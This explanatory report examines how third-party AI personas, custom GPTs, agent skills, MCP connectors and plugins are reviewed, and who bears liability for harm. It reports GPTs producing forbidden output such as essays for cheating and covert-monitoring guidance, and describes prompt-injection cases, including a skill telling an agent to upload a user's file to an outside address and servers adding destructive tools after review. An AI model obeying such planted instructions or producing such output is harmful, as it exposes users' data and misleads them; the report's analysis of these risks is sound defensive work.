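# Review and liability for third-party AI personas, skills and plugins

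## What third parties publish, and who stands between them and the user

A third-party package is anything that someone other than the maker of an AI system publishes to change how that system behaves or what it can do. It may be three lines of text that make a chatbot talk like an anime villain, or a program that lets an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) read and edit a company's files. Users find packages in directories (stores, hubs and catalogues). The large AI companies own some of these directories, and independent developers own others.

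*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of skill files on SkillsMP, just one directory, at over four million. When a package does damage, its author, the directory that listed it, the company whose program ran it and the supplier of the underlying model may all have had some chance to prevent it, but it is much less settled which of them had a duty to do so.

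### The packages

A persona is a package of instructions that gives a chatbot or agent a character, voice or role. The best-known place for them is Character.AI, a site where people make chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. It had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024. A creator there writes a name, a short description and a greeting, and can add a longer description and a free-form definition of up to 32,000 characters. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found that only a third of the characters they sampled had a long description and 4% had a definition. The greeting is therefore often the main text that shapes the conversation, because the user reads it first and the model starts from it. One of the ten most used characters in their data, with 197 million chats, is named "Psychologist" and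 opens with "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?"

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures with instructions and, optionally, uploaded files, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. A school librarian, say, could write instructions for recommending books by reading age and upload the library's catalogue. (OpenAI is retiring the format in favour of plugins, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a help page of November 2026.)

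A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent reads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, requires one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The specification's sample skill, "pdf-processing", extracts text from PDF files, fills in forms and merges documents. An agent loads every skill's name and description when it starts, and reads a skill's full instructions only when it judges the skill relevant to the task.

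An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI system through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. It can run on the user's machine or on a computer the publisher controls. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the official server of the code-hosting site GitHub, which then offered over 90 tools, including one that fetches proposed code changes and one that deletes files. Anthropic uses the term "connector" for an MCP server that a user links to its Claude models.

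A plugin bundles skills, MCP connections or both. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* gives the example of a "Project Updates" plugin that gathers news from Slack (a workplace chat service) and Linear (a task tracker) and drafts a weekly report. A skill in the plugin supplies the template, so each report has the same format.

### Instructions, access and change

Ordinary app stores inspect code, but much of what needs inspecting in these packages is prose, because the model treats the package's text as instructions. This is true even of MCP servers, which look more like conventional software. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains that an agent reads a server's descriptions of its tools as trusted context before it decides what data to send to them. A skill file consists entirely of instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with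 databases, where a well-built query sends the command and the user's values through separate channels, so that a value can never become a command. In a skill, the author's directions and any text the agent picks up along the way reach the model through a single channel, as the same kind of input.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a skill that summarises tables in CSV files. Its final step directs the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The theft needs no malicious code, so a reviewer who read only the scripts would approve the skill. Li and colleagues note that models respond differently to identical attacks of this sort, so a package can be dangerous in one application while its attack fails in another.

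Another difficulty is that a skill runs inside the agent's existing session, with whatever files, network connection and passwords the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 skill listings from two directories in July and August 2026 and inferred each skill's capabilities from its folder. Half showed evidence that they could run system commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% that they could send data over the network and 13% that they could reach credentials. The sample left out both the most popular skills and the ones nobody uses, so these percentages can't be applied to the directories as a whole. A skill may also need these capabilities for legitimate reasons, such as running commands to deploy a website, and only about one listing in twenty was judged suspicious or malicious.

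The user can see almost none of this when installing. In the skill format's "allowed-tools" field, the author names tools that the agent may use without asking. Unlike a phone app's permission list, the field does not stop the agent from using other tools. Of the 6,061 listings whose header Pandey and colleagues could parse, 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what the folder could do. Only the program that runs the skill can set real limits, and such programs vary. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) through Anthropic's programming interface, but under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it has full access to the user's computer unless the user switches on the agent's isolation modes.

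A remote MCP server stays on the publisher's machine, so the publisher can alter it at any time, including after approval, without changing anything the user or the directory holds. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the example of a server that gains a "delete_repository" tool in an update. As of November 2025, almost all host applications would have made the new tool available to the agent without telling the user. Anthropic states in its guidance on connectors it has reviewed that the developer controls the tools, "which can change after review". PromptArmor's *Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes* lists actual changes, including one connector that added 122 tools and another that went from reading data to writing it. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this problem, so its headline rate deserves some caution, but the individual changes are of a kind anyone can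 check.

Installing a skill copies a folder, and the copy stays the same until someone updates it. But approval is tied to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its text. Li and colleagues observe that anyone who edits an installed skill, whether the author or someone who has stolen the author's password, inherits the consent the user gave to the earlier version. If a skill includes a script that downloads more code when it runs, that code also runs under the earlier consent, even though no one has edited the skill.

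### From publisher to user

Five roles lie between the writing of a package and its effect on a person.

| Role | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The package's text and code; for a remote server, the running service | What the host application sends to the publisher's server |
| Directory | Which packages it lists, how it labels them, when it removes them | The submitted files and descriptions, but not the inner workings of a remote server |
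| Host application | Which packages load, what they may reach, when the user must approve an action | The whole conversation and every call to a tool |
| Model provider | The model, and so how it handles conflicting instructions | The text that the host application passes to the model |
| User | What to install, connect and approve | The listing and the output; the instructions and scripts only if the package is open to inspection |

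It is hardest to establish how much the publisher can see. The official Model Context Protocol documentation states that a server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host application. A hostile publisher can work around this design principle. OpenAI warns developers that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context, which is the text the model is working from at that moment. This is possible because the model writes the requests sent to the server, and the server's own descriptions influence what the model includes in them. Custom GPTs have a similar gap. Their builders cannot view users' conversations, but a GPT connected to an outside service may send that service relevant parts of what the user typed, and OpenAI states that it does not audit or control what happens to the data afterwards.

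Control over consequences splits up too. OpenAI's help page on plugins tells users of the Coinbase plugin, which connects ChatGPT to a cryptocurrency exchange, that OpenAI cannot see their Coinbase account or reverse a trade. Disconnecting the plugin does not cancel an order already submitted, and a message in the chat does not prove that a trade went through. A user with a wrong trade has to go to Coinbase; a user whose plugin will not install has to go to OpenAI. (As of November 2026 the page has to add that asking ChatGPT how to reach Coinbase does not open a support case there.)

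One company can hold several of these roles. Character.AI runs the directory, the chat application and the model that generates every character's replies. Only the publishers are outsiders, usually hobbyists. Creators own their characters under the August 2025 terms of service, which Terms.Law (2026) quotes in an automated review, but the same clause gives the company a perpetual licence to use them "for any purpose". The company also decides who sees a character and what the model will say as that character.

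At the other extreme, there may be no company between the publisher and the user. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public directory of skills. Someone who installs a skill from ClawHub is both the user and the operator of the host application. If they also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, no outside firm sees the conversation or supplies the output. ClawHub can delist a bad skill, but installed copies remain. The publisher may also be untraceable, since Li and colleagues found no skill marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity.

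### Two kinds of harm

Some packages are made to do damage, steal passwords or files, or take control of a machine. Attackers placed hundreds of such skills on ClawHub in early 2026. Anyone who finds the harmful part can point to it, whether it is a script or a sentence like the one about uploading the CSV file. The boundary between these packages and others is not always clear, so Yang and colleagues sort skills by intent as well as by harm. They call a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, suspicious if the intent is unclear, and risky if the purpose is legitimate but the behaviour could still do damage. A backup script that carelessly exposes private files would count as risky, although its author's good intentions would not reduce the harm to the user.

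Other harm comes from the conversation itself. Lee and Joseph mention the lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after weeks of intense exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*. A character like that need not contain any code or take any data, and its greeting may be innocuous. Any injury to the user would come from what the model produces over hundreds of messages with one person, which no reviewer can read in advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for skills, since inspecting a skill's contents does not reveal everything those contents will elicit across all the requests users might make. A reviewer who found no sign of password theft in the "Psychologist" character, which has had 197 million chats, would still not have settled whether a stranger's chatbot should use that name.

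### Four legal terms

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A person who sues for it must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their injury. What counts as reasonable depends heavily on what the defendant knew or should have foreseen.

Product liability is legal responsibility for harm that a defective product causes, sometimes without proof of carelessness. American courts usually distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. People can bring claims against sellers and distributors as well as the maker, but only if the item counts as a product.

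Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop, and it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. It determines which party to the contract bears the cost, but does not by itself remove an outsider's right to sue either of them. Character.AI's August 2025 terms contain an indemnity, which Terms.Law reads as a promise by users to cover the company for "any and all losses" connected with their use of the service.

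## OpenAI's GPT Store, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced custom GPTs in November 2023 and opened a public catalogue of them, the GPT Store, in early 2024. The company ran everything between a GPT's publisher and its users, including the catalogue, the chat application and the model, except for any outside services the GPT called. Users could not see a public GPT's instructions, so an outsider checking whether it broke the rules could only read its listing and test it in conversation.

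### How a GPT got in

A builder (OpenAI's word for someone who makes a GPT) wrote the instructions in an editor, tried them in a preview, and chose whether to keep the GPT private, share it with colleagues or anyone with the link, or publish it in the store. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, in a copy of 6 November 2026, publishing in the store could require the builder to choose a category, confirm that the GPT met OpenAI's policies, and complete a profile. For a personal account, the profile could require a light identity check, through billing details or ownership of a web domain.

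Some GPTs had "actions", which are connections to outside services that the builder defines. Each public action needed a valid link to a privacy policy. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Carrillo and colleagues on GPTs whose outside services collected extensive personal data. The GPTs' privacy policies very often failed to disclose this collection properly.

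As of November 2026, OpenAI says only that a GPT "may be checked automatically" against its sharing and policy requirements, while Rodriguez and colleagues describe a review before publication that was partly automated and partly manual. If a GPT failed, its builder could change it and try again, keep it for private use, or appeal if OpenAI offered an appeal. Builders could keep editing a GPT after it passed, and pressing "Update" sent the changes to the live version. OpenAI does not mention a new review at that point on its publishing page.

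### What the rules banned and what the front page promoted

OpenAI's policies prohibited sexually explicit or suggestive content, tailored medical and legal advice, the promotion of cheating, help with gambling, impersonation and interference with voting. They also banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Some of these rules are easier to apply to a listing than others. The listing for a pornography generator usually makes its purpose clear, but whether an essay-writing GPT helps a student cheat depends on whether the student hands in the essay.

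In September 2024, Gizmodo's *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice* identified more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break OpenAI's rules. A search for "NSFW" returned an image generator with over 10,000 uses, whose chat window linked to a site selling AI pornography. Bypass Turnitin Detection, advertised as a way for students to get past a plagiarism checker, and DoctorGPT, which offered "evidence-based medical information and advice", each had over 25,000 uses. On 2 September the store's front page was promoting at least three apparent violators, including a "Therapist – Psychologist" chatbot and BypassGPT, a tool for evading AI-writing detectors with more than 50,000 uses.

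After Gizmodo sent OpenAI the list, the pornography generators, deepfake makers and sports-betting bots disappeared from the store. Many of the cheating tools and medical advisers stayed up, some still on the home page. An OpenAI spokesperson, Taya Christianson, replied that the company had acted against GPTs that violated its policies, and that it found them through "a combination of automated systems, human review, and user reports". Other outlets had already alerted OpenAI to similar problems.

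OpenAI may have read some of its rules more narrowly than the journalists did. A GPT that gives general medical information is arguably not giving "tailored" advice, but it is hard to find a reading that allows a tool named Bypass Turnitin Detection. The front page also matters more for responsibility than the total does. A directory's operator can plausibly say that nobody had time to look at an obscure listing, but that excuse is much weaker for a listing it promotes to every visitor, even if a popularity ranking put it on the front page.

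### Testing 782 GPTs

Gizmodo's list could show that violations were easy to find, but not how common they were. Rodriguez and colleagues built an automated test to measure this for three of OpenAI's rules. They searched the store for keywords related to each rule, such as "girlfriend" and "sex" for romance, "hacker" and "coding" for cybersecurity, and "homework" and "exam" for academic work. They found 821 GPTs. Nineteen had no description and 20 failed for technical reasons, which left 782.

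The researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write prompts based on each GPT's title and description. Each prompt directly requested something the relevant rule forbade. A cybersecurity prompt, for example, might ask how to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. A program then submitted five such prompts to the GPT through the ordinary ChatGPT website. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the answers against an expanded version of the rule, which they had written because OpenAI's wording was too brief to apply consistently. They classified a GPT as non-compliant if any of its five answers broke the rule.

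The researchers also prepared prompts that hid the request inside role-play or a story, but left them out of the main test, partly because human annotators could not agree on what counted as a violation. Agreement was 0.83 for the direct prompts and 0.13 for the disguised ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On direct prompts, the automated judge matched a human annotator in 39 of 40 cases, which is a good score but on a small sample.

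| Category | OpenAI's rule | What the test counted as a violation, among other things | GPTs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | "We don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship" | Romantic role-play; sustained affectionate language that presents the GPT as a partner | 98.0% |
| Academic | "Don't misuse the platform to engage in academic dishonesty" | Completing assignments; writing work for a student to submit as their own | About two-thirds |
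| Cybersecurity | "Don't compromise the privacy of others" | Guidance for phishing, covert monitoring or unauthorised access | 7.4% |
| All 782 | | | 58.7% (459 GPTs) |

The overall figure of 58.7% depends on how many GPTs each set of keywords returned. More hacking GPTs in the sample would have lowered it, and more girlfriend GPTs would have raised it. The results by category are more informative, but they need to be read alongside the middle columns of the table. One of the most widely used GPTs in the Academic group offered to search and summarise documents, and its advertised purpose had nothing to do with cheating. It failed because it wrote a complete university essay when asked for one.

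The cybersecurity failures often occurred when the prompt omitted a phrase that would have led the GPT to refuse. One GPT gave technical guidance for a monitoring tool when the request mentioned network administration, but refused when the request said the targets had not consented. It helped again when the prompt did not mention consent.

### Whose violation it was

Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same prompts to plain ChatGPT, running GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They were able to repeat 688 of the 782 sets. With GPT-4, both the custom GPT and the plain model produced a violation in 348 sets, and neither did in 292. Only the custom GPT produced one in 34 sets, and only the plain model in 14. The results with GPT-4o were almost identical. Of the 382 custom GPTs that produced a violation in this comparison, 91% did so on prompts that also produced a violation from plain GPT-4.

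If a study-help GPT writes an essay for a student when ChatGPT would have done the same, it is hard to blame the builder's instructions. Taking the GPT down would not stop the student from getting the essay from ChatGPT. OpenAI was best placed to prevent the violation because it trained the model. It also wrote the GPT Store's rules and decided who had broken them, so it was holding builders to a standard that its own model did not meet. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this leaves builders less able to produce a compliant GPT. Builders could still write limits into their instructions, but a person suing one of them over such an essay would have trouble showing what the customisation had added.

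This reasoning works less well for the Romantic group. OpenAI's rule concerned what a GPT was *dedicated* to, and plain ChatGPT is not dedicated to romance even if it will role-play it when asked, but the test gave both the same label. The test also gave the plain model prompts tailored to the custom GPT's description, so the prompts themselves supplied some of the romantic theme. Several Romantic GPTs went further than the plain model ever did under comparable prompts, adopting explicit romantic personas or inserting links to outside services that advertised similar chatbots. Somebody had added those links, and for such GPTs the builder is an obvious person to hold responsible, alongside the store that accepted them.

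OpenAI replied five days after the researchers emailed their evidence. It expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which they considered unworkable at that scale. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone, including ones built for black-hat hacking, simulated romantic partners and sexual guidance for teenagers.

Cost does not explain such a limited response. Writing the prompts and judging the answers cost $10.06 for all 782 GPTs, or a little over a cent each. The researchers' total excludes the computing cost of the GPTs' own answers, which came through the ChatGPT website. A human reviewer who spent five minutes on each GPT would cost roughly $1.25 per GPT in wages. At the automated rate, testing three-quarters of a million GPTs once would cost under $10,000. That would test each GPT against only one rule, and someone would still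 have to decide what to do about violations that came from the model.

### GPTracker's search of the store

*GPTracker* (2025), a paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes software that over eight months collected 755,297 GPTs from the store and recorded 28,464 conversation flows with GPTs. Using a language-model scoring system and human review, the researchers classified 2,051 GPTs as misused and sorted them into ten forbidden scenarios, including "Illegal Activity".

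The researchers also examined how misused GPTs had passed OpenAI's review. Some builders left their purpose out of the description, while others redirected users to another web address or connected the GPT to an outside service. In the Illegal Activity scenario, misused GPTs that called an outside service had an answer rate 22.81% higher, on average, than other misused GPTs. The researchers then checked the web addresses they had found with VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many security scanners. It flagged 50 domains, which appeared on 446 GPTs, as malicious. Thirty-three of the domains were labeled as phishing and 28 as malware; some had both labels.

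These findings limit how far the base-model result excuses builders. Plain ChatGPT does not include a link to a phishing site or a connection to a stranger's server unless a builder adds one. Automated checks can look for a known malicious domain without having to determine whether the model's behaviour comes from the builder or the base model.

On 11 September 2024 the researchers reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI. By 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were no longer in the store, compared with seven removals after the report by Rodriguez and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that people had reviewed the GPTs on the GPTracker list for misuse, while many of those that Rodriguez and colleagues flagged had done only what ChatGPT does. OpenAI could evidently act quickly on a good list, but the removals suggest that more than a thousand GPTs it was willing to take down had passed its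 own checks and stayed up until outsiders reported them.

### Why 58.7% and 2,051 do not conflict

The 2,051 GPTs are 0.27% of everything GPTracker collected. This figure seems to contradict the 58.7% figure, and either could mislead if quoted as "the violation rate of the GPT Store".

First, the samples differ. Rodriguez and colleagues searched three areas where violations were likely, using the search term "girlfriend" for one of them. GPTracker collected whatever GPTs it could, including recipe helpers and logo designers. Nobody has claimed that the 58.7% rate applies to GPTracker's collection, which would imply about 443,000 rule-breaking GPTs.

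The two studies also counted different things. In the smaller study, a GPT failed if it could produce one forbidden answer when asked directly. GPTracker looked for GPTs that people were misusing. The document-summarising GPT that wrote an essay on request would count in the first study but probably not in the second.

The 0.27% figure is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. The 28,464 conversation flows could have covered at most about 4% of the GPTs that GPTracker collected, so the researchers had only the listings for the great majority, and they found that some builders wrote innocent listings on purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues also call their own rates a lower bound, because longer conversations or cleverer prompts might bring out violations that their five blunt questions missed. But that bound applies only to the GPTs they tested, under their expanded reading of the rules, which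 OpenAI might not accept, especially for essays.

### Retirement

OpenAI began winding down the store by barring personal accounts, including paid ones, from creating new GPTs. The restriction appeared in OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* by 18 August 2026, when a user quoted it in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on the company's forum. On 11 September, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire the whole GPT format in favour of plugins. Affected Enterprise workspaces, which are company accounts, lost the ability to create new GPTs on 26 October.

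OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans. Its help page of 25 November gives workspaces under FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services) and workspaces with an approved deferral until 28 February 2027. FedRAMP workspaces could also keep creating GPTs after the October cutoff. OpenAI has changed some of these dates. Its help pages still gave 11 February for the exceptions on 6 November, and Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) reports that the Enterprise creation cutoff was originally 25 September.

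A public GPT follows the retirement timetable of the workspace where it was created, whatever plan its users are on. For example, a September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that a public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace goes through the Enterprise transition even if the person using it has a personal account. On the retirement date, the GPT and its page become inaccessible. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) explains that permission to use someone else's GPT does not include permission to migrate it. Only the creator can do that, and access to the old GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it.

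When a public GPT is converted to a plugin, the plugin starts out private, according to Digital Matters. Instructions, knowledge files and connected apps carry over, but custom actions, past conversations and sharing settings do not. The creator has to choose again whom to share it with, and OpenAI reviews plugins for its public directory under a separate process. A GPT that its builder does not convert will disappear. Someone who followed a medical GPT's advice in November and wants to show in January what its page had promised would then need their own saved copy or OpenAI's records.

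The shutdown also reduced what a builder could gain from an appeal. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, in a copy of 31 October 2026, limits appeals to policy and moderation decisions. Builders appealed through a link in the notification email or a web form. While waiting, they could usually keep using the GPT privately but could not edit or share it. If an appeal succeeded, OpenAI lifted the policy restriction and sent instructions for any sharing options the account still had. A successful appeal did not allow a personal account to create or publish a new GPT, nor did it reopen creation in an Enterprise workspace after the cutoff or change the retirement timetable. A hobbyist could therefore convince OpenAI that it had blocked a GPT by mistake and still be unable to put it in the store. The page leaves unclear what happened after a denied appeal, because its section on denials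 repeats the text about approvals.

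## OpenAI's plugin directory and Anthropic's directories

The plugins that are replacing custom GPTs go through more checks than the GPTs did. The process began on 17 December 2025, when OpenAI's announcement *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* opened a new directory inside ChatGPT to outside developers. Anthropic has a comparable directory for plugins and another for connectors. Neither company dates its instructions to publishers, and both have rewritten them since July 2026. The processes described below are those in place in early December 2026.

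### A notes plugin at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* includes a made-up example plugin, Acme Notes, which lets ChatGPT search and summarise the notes a user keeps with Acme. It has a skill that helps new users get started and a connection to Acme's remote MCP server, which has one tool for searching notes and another for reading them.

Acme must first prove who it is. A company goes through business verification and a person through individual verification, and the directory shows the verified name. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a plugin submitted under an unverified name will fail review. This is an advance because OpenAI will know who published Acme Notes if the plugin steals something. Li and colleagues had found no skill marketplace that tied publication to a verified identity.

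Acme then uploads the plugin as a ZIP file, and OpenAI's software checks the listing's text and links and scans the skill. According to an OpenAI error guide online in July 2026, every bundled skill had to pass safety and security scans, which could take up to two hours.

The server needs its own check because it stays on Acme's machines. OpenAI gives Acme a code to post at a fixed address on Acme's web domain. Only someone who controls the domain can do that, so a stranger can't submit Acme's server as their own. OpenAI then connects to the server and records each tool's name, description and input format. It also records whether Acme has labeled each tool as read-only, as potentially destructive, and as able to reach the open internet.

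OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* explains that the application's safeguards use these labels, so a tool that deletes notes but is labelled "read-only" could do more damage than one labelled accurately. The guidelines no longer require publishers to justify each label in writing, although the server requirements still mention such justifications.

Some problems block submission until Acme fixes them. Others go to the review team along with the plugin.

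For the review, Acme supplies a login to a test account with sample data, a video of the plugin working, and eight test cases. Five describe what the plugin should do. In OpenAI's example, these are finding notes about a launch, opening a particular note, summarising decisions, listing action items, and reporting that it found nothing when asked about a project that has no notes. The other three are requests the plugin should not carry out, which are to transfer $100, delete all the user's notes, and show notes from a workspace the user cannot access.

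Acme writes all eight test cases itself, which limits what they can reveal. They will expose a plugin that is broken or does more than it should when asked. But a publisher who meant to copy every note to a second server would submit eight cases that pass, because the copying would not show in the answers. OpenAI's list of common reasons for rejection is also mostly about quality: reviewers could not log in, a test case gave the wrong result, or a label did not match what the tool does. The one substantial privacy check on the list is that reviewers reject a plugin if its server returns kinds of personal data that its privacy policy does not disclose.

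It is unclear how often a person reviews a plugin. The submission guide refers to a review team, but OpenAI says elsewhere only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". A plugin that contains only skills needs no test cases or video. Yang and colleagues' CSV skill, which told the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, would have been scanned and perhaps read by a person, but its publisher would not have had to demonstrate it.

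If OpenAI approves Acme Notes, Acme chooses when to publish it. Users can then find it by searching for its name or following a direct link. It appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it, based on its usefulness and user satisfaction. This selection makes OpenAI more clearly responsible for what it promotes than it was when the GPT Store's front page featured BypassGPT.

If OpenAI rejects the plugin, Acme can fix and resubmit it, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long any of this takes. It reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice, though the publisher can appeal.

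### The same plugin at Anthropic

Acme would need to make two submissions to Anthropic, one for the plugin's files and one for the server, which Anthropic treats as a connector.

The plugin's files come from a repository on GitHub, a project folder that keeps a history of every change. Anthropic checks with GitHub whether the submitter's account has permission to change that repository. This shows that the submitter controls the code, but it reveals less about who the submitter is than OpenAI's identity verification does, though Anthropic's directory policy does require "verified contact information". The repository can stay private during the review but must be public before the plugin goes live. Anyone can then read the plugin's instructions to Claude, which was never possible with a stranger's GPT.

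Acme runs Anthropic's validation checks and fixes whatever blocks submission. It then answers questions about how the plugin uses personal data, how long it keeps data, and whether it sends data to services that Acme has not declared as connectors. Acme also states whether the plugin is aimed at under-18s, makes four policy acknowledgements, and submits the plugin. Anthropic validates it again and runs a security scan on the latest commit, the most recent saved state of the repository.

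A version that passes every check is ready to publish. Anthropic holds a version with certain findings until a reviewer has read and cleared it. If a version fails, Anthropic lists the rules it broke. For a failed security scan, the list may give only a category, such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". The category can help an honest developer find a mistake, but a dishonest developer can also learn from it roughly what the scan detected.

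By default, after each version of the plugin passes, Acme presses "Publish" and an Anthropic reviewer then publishes it. Anthropic can relax this so that the reviewer publishes only the first version, or so that Acme publishes the first version itself. In both cases, later versions that pass go live automatically unless Acme has switched auto-publishing off or the plugin is waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic does not say whether the reviewer reads a version that has already passed, so the default process may or may not include a second inspection.

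If an update fails the security scan, users keep the last published version, and newer versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. Someone who had taken over Acme's GitHub account therefore could not keep adjusting a malicious update until it passed. But if the first attempt passed, auto-publishing would release it to users.

Anthropic may refuse a single version of a plugin or reject the whole submission. A rejection stops further scanning until Acme resubmits, and a failed security scan on a plugin that has never been published counts as a rejection. Acme can appeal each decision once. It has to appeal a rejection before editing or resubmitting the plugin, and a new commit ends any appeal over a refused version. In practice, a developer has to choose between appealing and fixing the plugin, and most will probably fix it even when they think the scan was wrong.

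Acme can later ask Anthropic to delist the plugin. People who have installed it then stop receiving updates, and Anthropic says their copies "may be removed". Because removal isn't guaranteed, some users could be left running a faulty version if Acme delists the plugin over a security hole.

Publishers also accept directory terms in which they agree to indemnify Anthropic.

In an August guide for people who maintain Claude Code plugins, the software company Red Hat (2026) warned that users "rely entirely on your personal engineering discipline" because there are no platform guardrails. This contradicts Anthropic's description if it refers to plugins in the official directory. It is closer to the truth for plugins installed from a developer's own catalogue. Red Hat's more general point holds in both cases: installing a plugin means trusting everyone who can alter the developer's releases,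 and an automated scan reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

### What "Verified" means

Acme submits its server through a different portal process from its files. Acme enters the server's address, the portal reads the server's tools, and Acme accepts seven policy acknowledgements on subjects including financial transactions, prompt injection (text that manipulates a model into following someone else's instructions) and the collection of conversation data. Anthropic scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. A person also reviews some submissions.

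Anthropic says it does not require technical proof that a connector's publisher owns the domain. Its policy requires publishers to verify that they own or control the services they connect to, and its portal includes a question about whose service it is. OpenAI, by contrast, requires publishers to post a code on their own domain.

Anthropic is more specific about how tools should be designed and described. It rejects a catch-all tool that can both read and change data, even if the description explains which operations are safe, so the developer has to split it into separate tools. This separation gives the read-only label some value, because Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. Anthropic also rejects tool descriptions that promote products, try to override system instructions, or tell Claude to behave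 in ways unrelated to the tool.

Every connector a user can add to Claude falls under one of three labels:

| Label | Who adds it | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The publisher submits it; Anthropic selects it for further review | Tested each tool for quality and compatibility, and found that the connector met the directory policy at the time |
| Community | The publisher submits it | Scanned it automatically, without an in-depth review |
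| Custom | The user, or an organisation's owner, enters the server's address | Nothing |

A publisher can't apply for the Verified label. Anthropic uses an automated assessment to pick out listings that seem highly useful to Claude users, and reviewers then try every tool. The most useful connectors therefore get the closest review, and they probably account for a large share of use. Because this process doesn't pick out the most dangerous connectors, an obscure one that can delete a company's files could stay at the Community level indefinitely.

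In July 2026, Anthropic's *Connectors directory* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for security, reliability, and compatibility". Anthropic now says that verification "isn't a security audit". Somebody harmed by a Verified connector in December would find this disclaimer instead of the express statement about security that somebody harmed in July could have cited.

Once connected, a Community connector's tools have the same access as a Verified connector's, apart from some features of embedded apps. Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. But Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a conversation, including Community ones, and a user who accepts the suggestion may reasonably think that Anthropic has vouched for the connector.

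Claude never suggests Custom connectors, but they can be extensions of a listed product. A company can list a connector with safe defaults and give business customers a separate address with greater permissions, an arrangement Anthropic supports. The customer adds the second address as a Custom connector, so Anthropic has not reviewed the more powerful version.

OpenAI works with selected developers to review their plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, and marks those plugins "OpenAI Verified". It warns organisations that the badge does not replace their own privacy, security or vendor review. The badge is easy to confuse with the identity check, because every publisher in the public directory is a "verified developer" but only some plugins carry the badge. Anthropic runs a basic automated review on every plugin in its catalogue and gives some a further "Anthropic Verified" badge.

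### The content rules

OpenAI and Anthropic ban many of the same things, but the details differ.

| Subject | OpenAI's plugin guidelines | Anthropic's directory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | No concealed behaviour; encoding an instruction does not exempt it from the rules | No hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions at all; people must be able to read all guidance to the model |
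| Instructions fetched from outside | No explicit rule | A package must not direct Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from external sources |
| Interference with other tools | No steering the model towards or away from other plugins; no telling it to call another plugin to finish a task | No making Claude call other software, or interfering when it does, unless the user wants this |
| Data collection | Only what the task needs; no full chat history, payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers or passwords | Only what the function needs; no surplus conversation data, even for logs; no extracting Claude's memory, chat history or users' files |
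| Financial transactions | No money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades; sales of physical goods allowed | No transfers of money or other assets, and no financial transactions for users, without Anthropic's written permission |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Plugins must be suitable for them, and must not target children under 13 | No rule; the plugin submission form asks whether the plugin is intended for people under 18 |

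Anthropic's rule on hidden instructions is easier to enforce than OpenAI's because a scanner can detect a block of encoded text without working out what its author wanted. Under OpenAI's wording, someone has to decode the text and decide whether it conceals behaviour or breaks another rule. However, Anthropic will occasionally reject something harmless.

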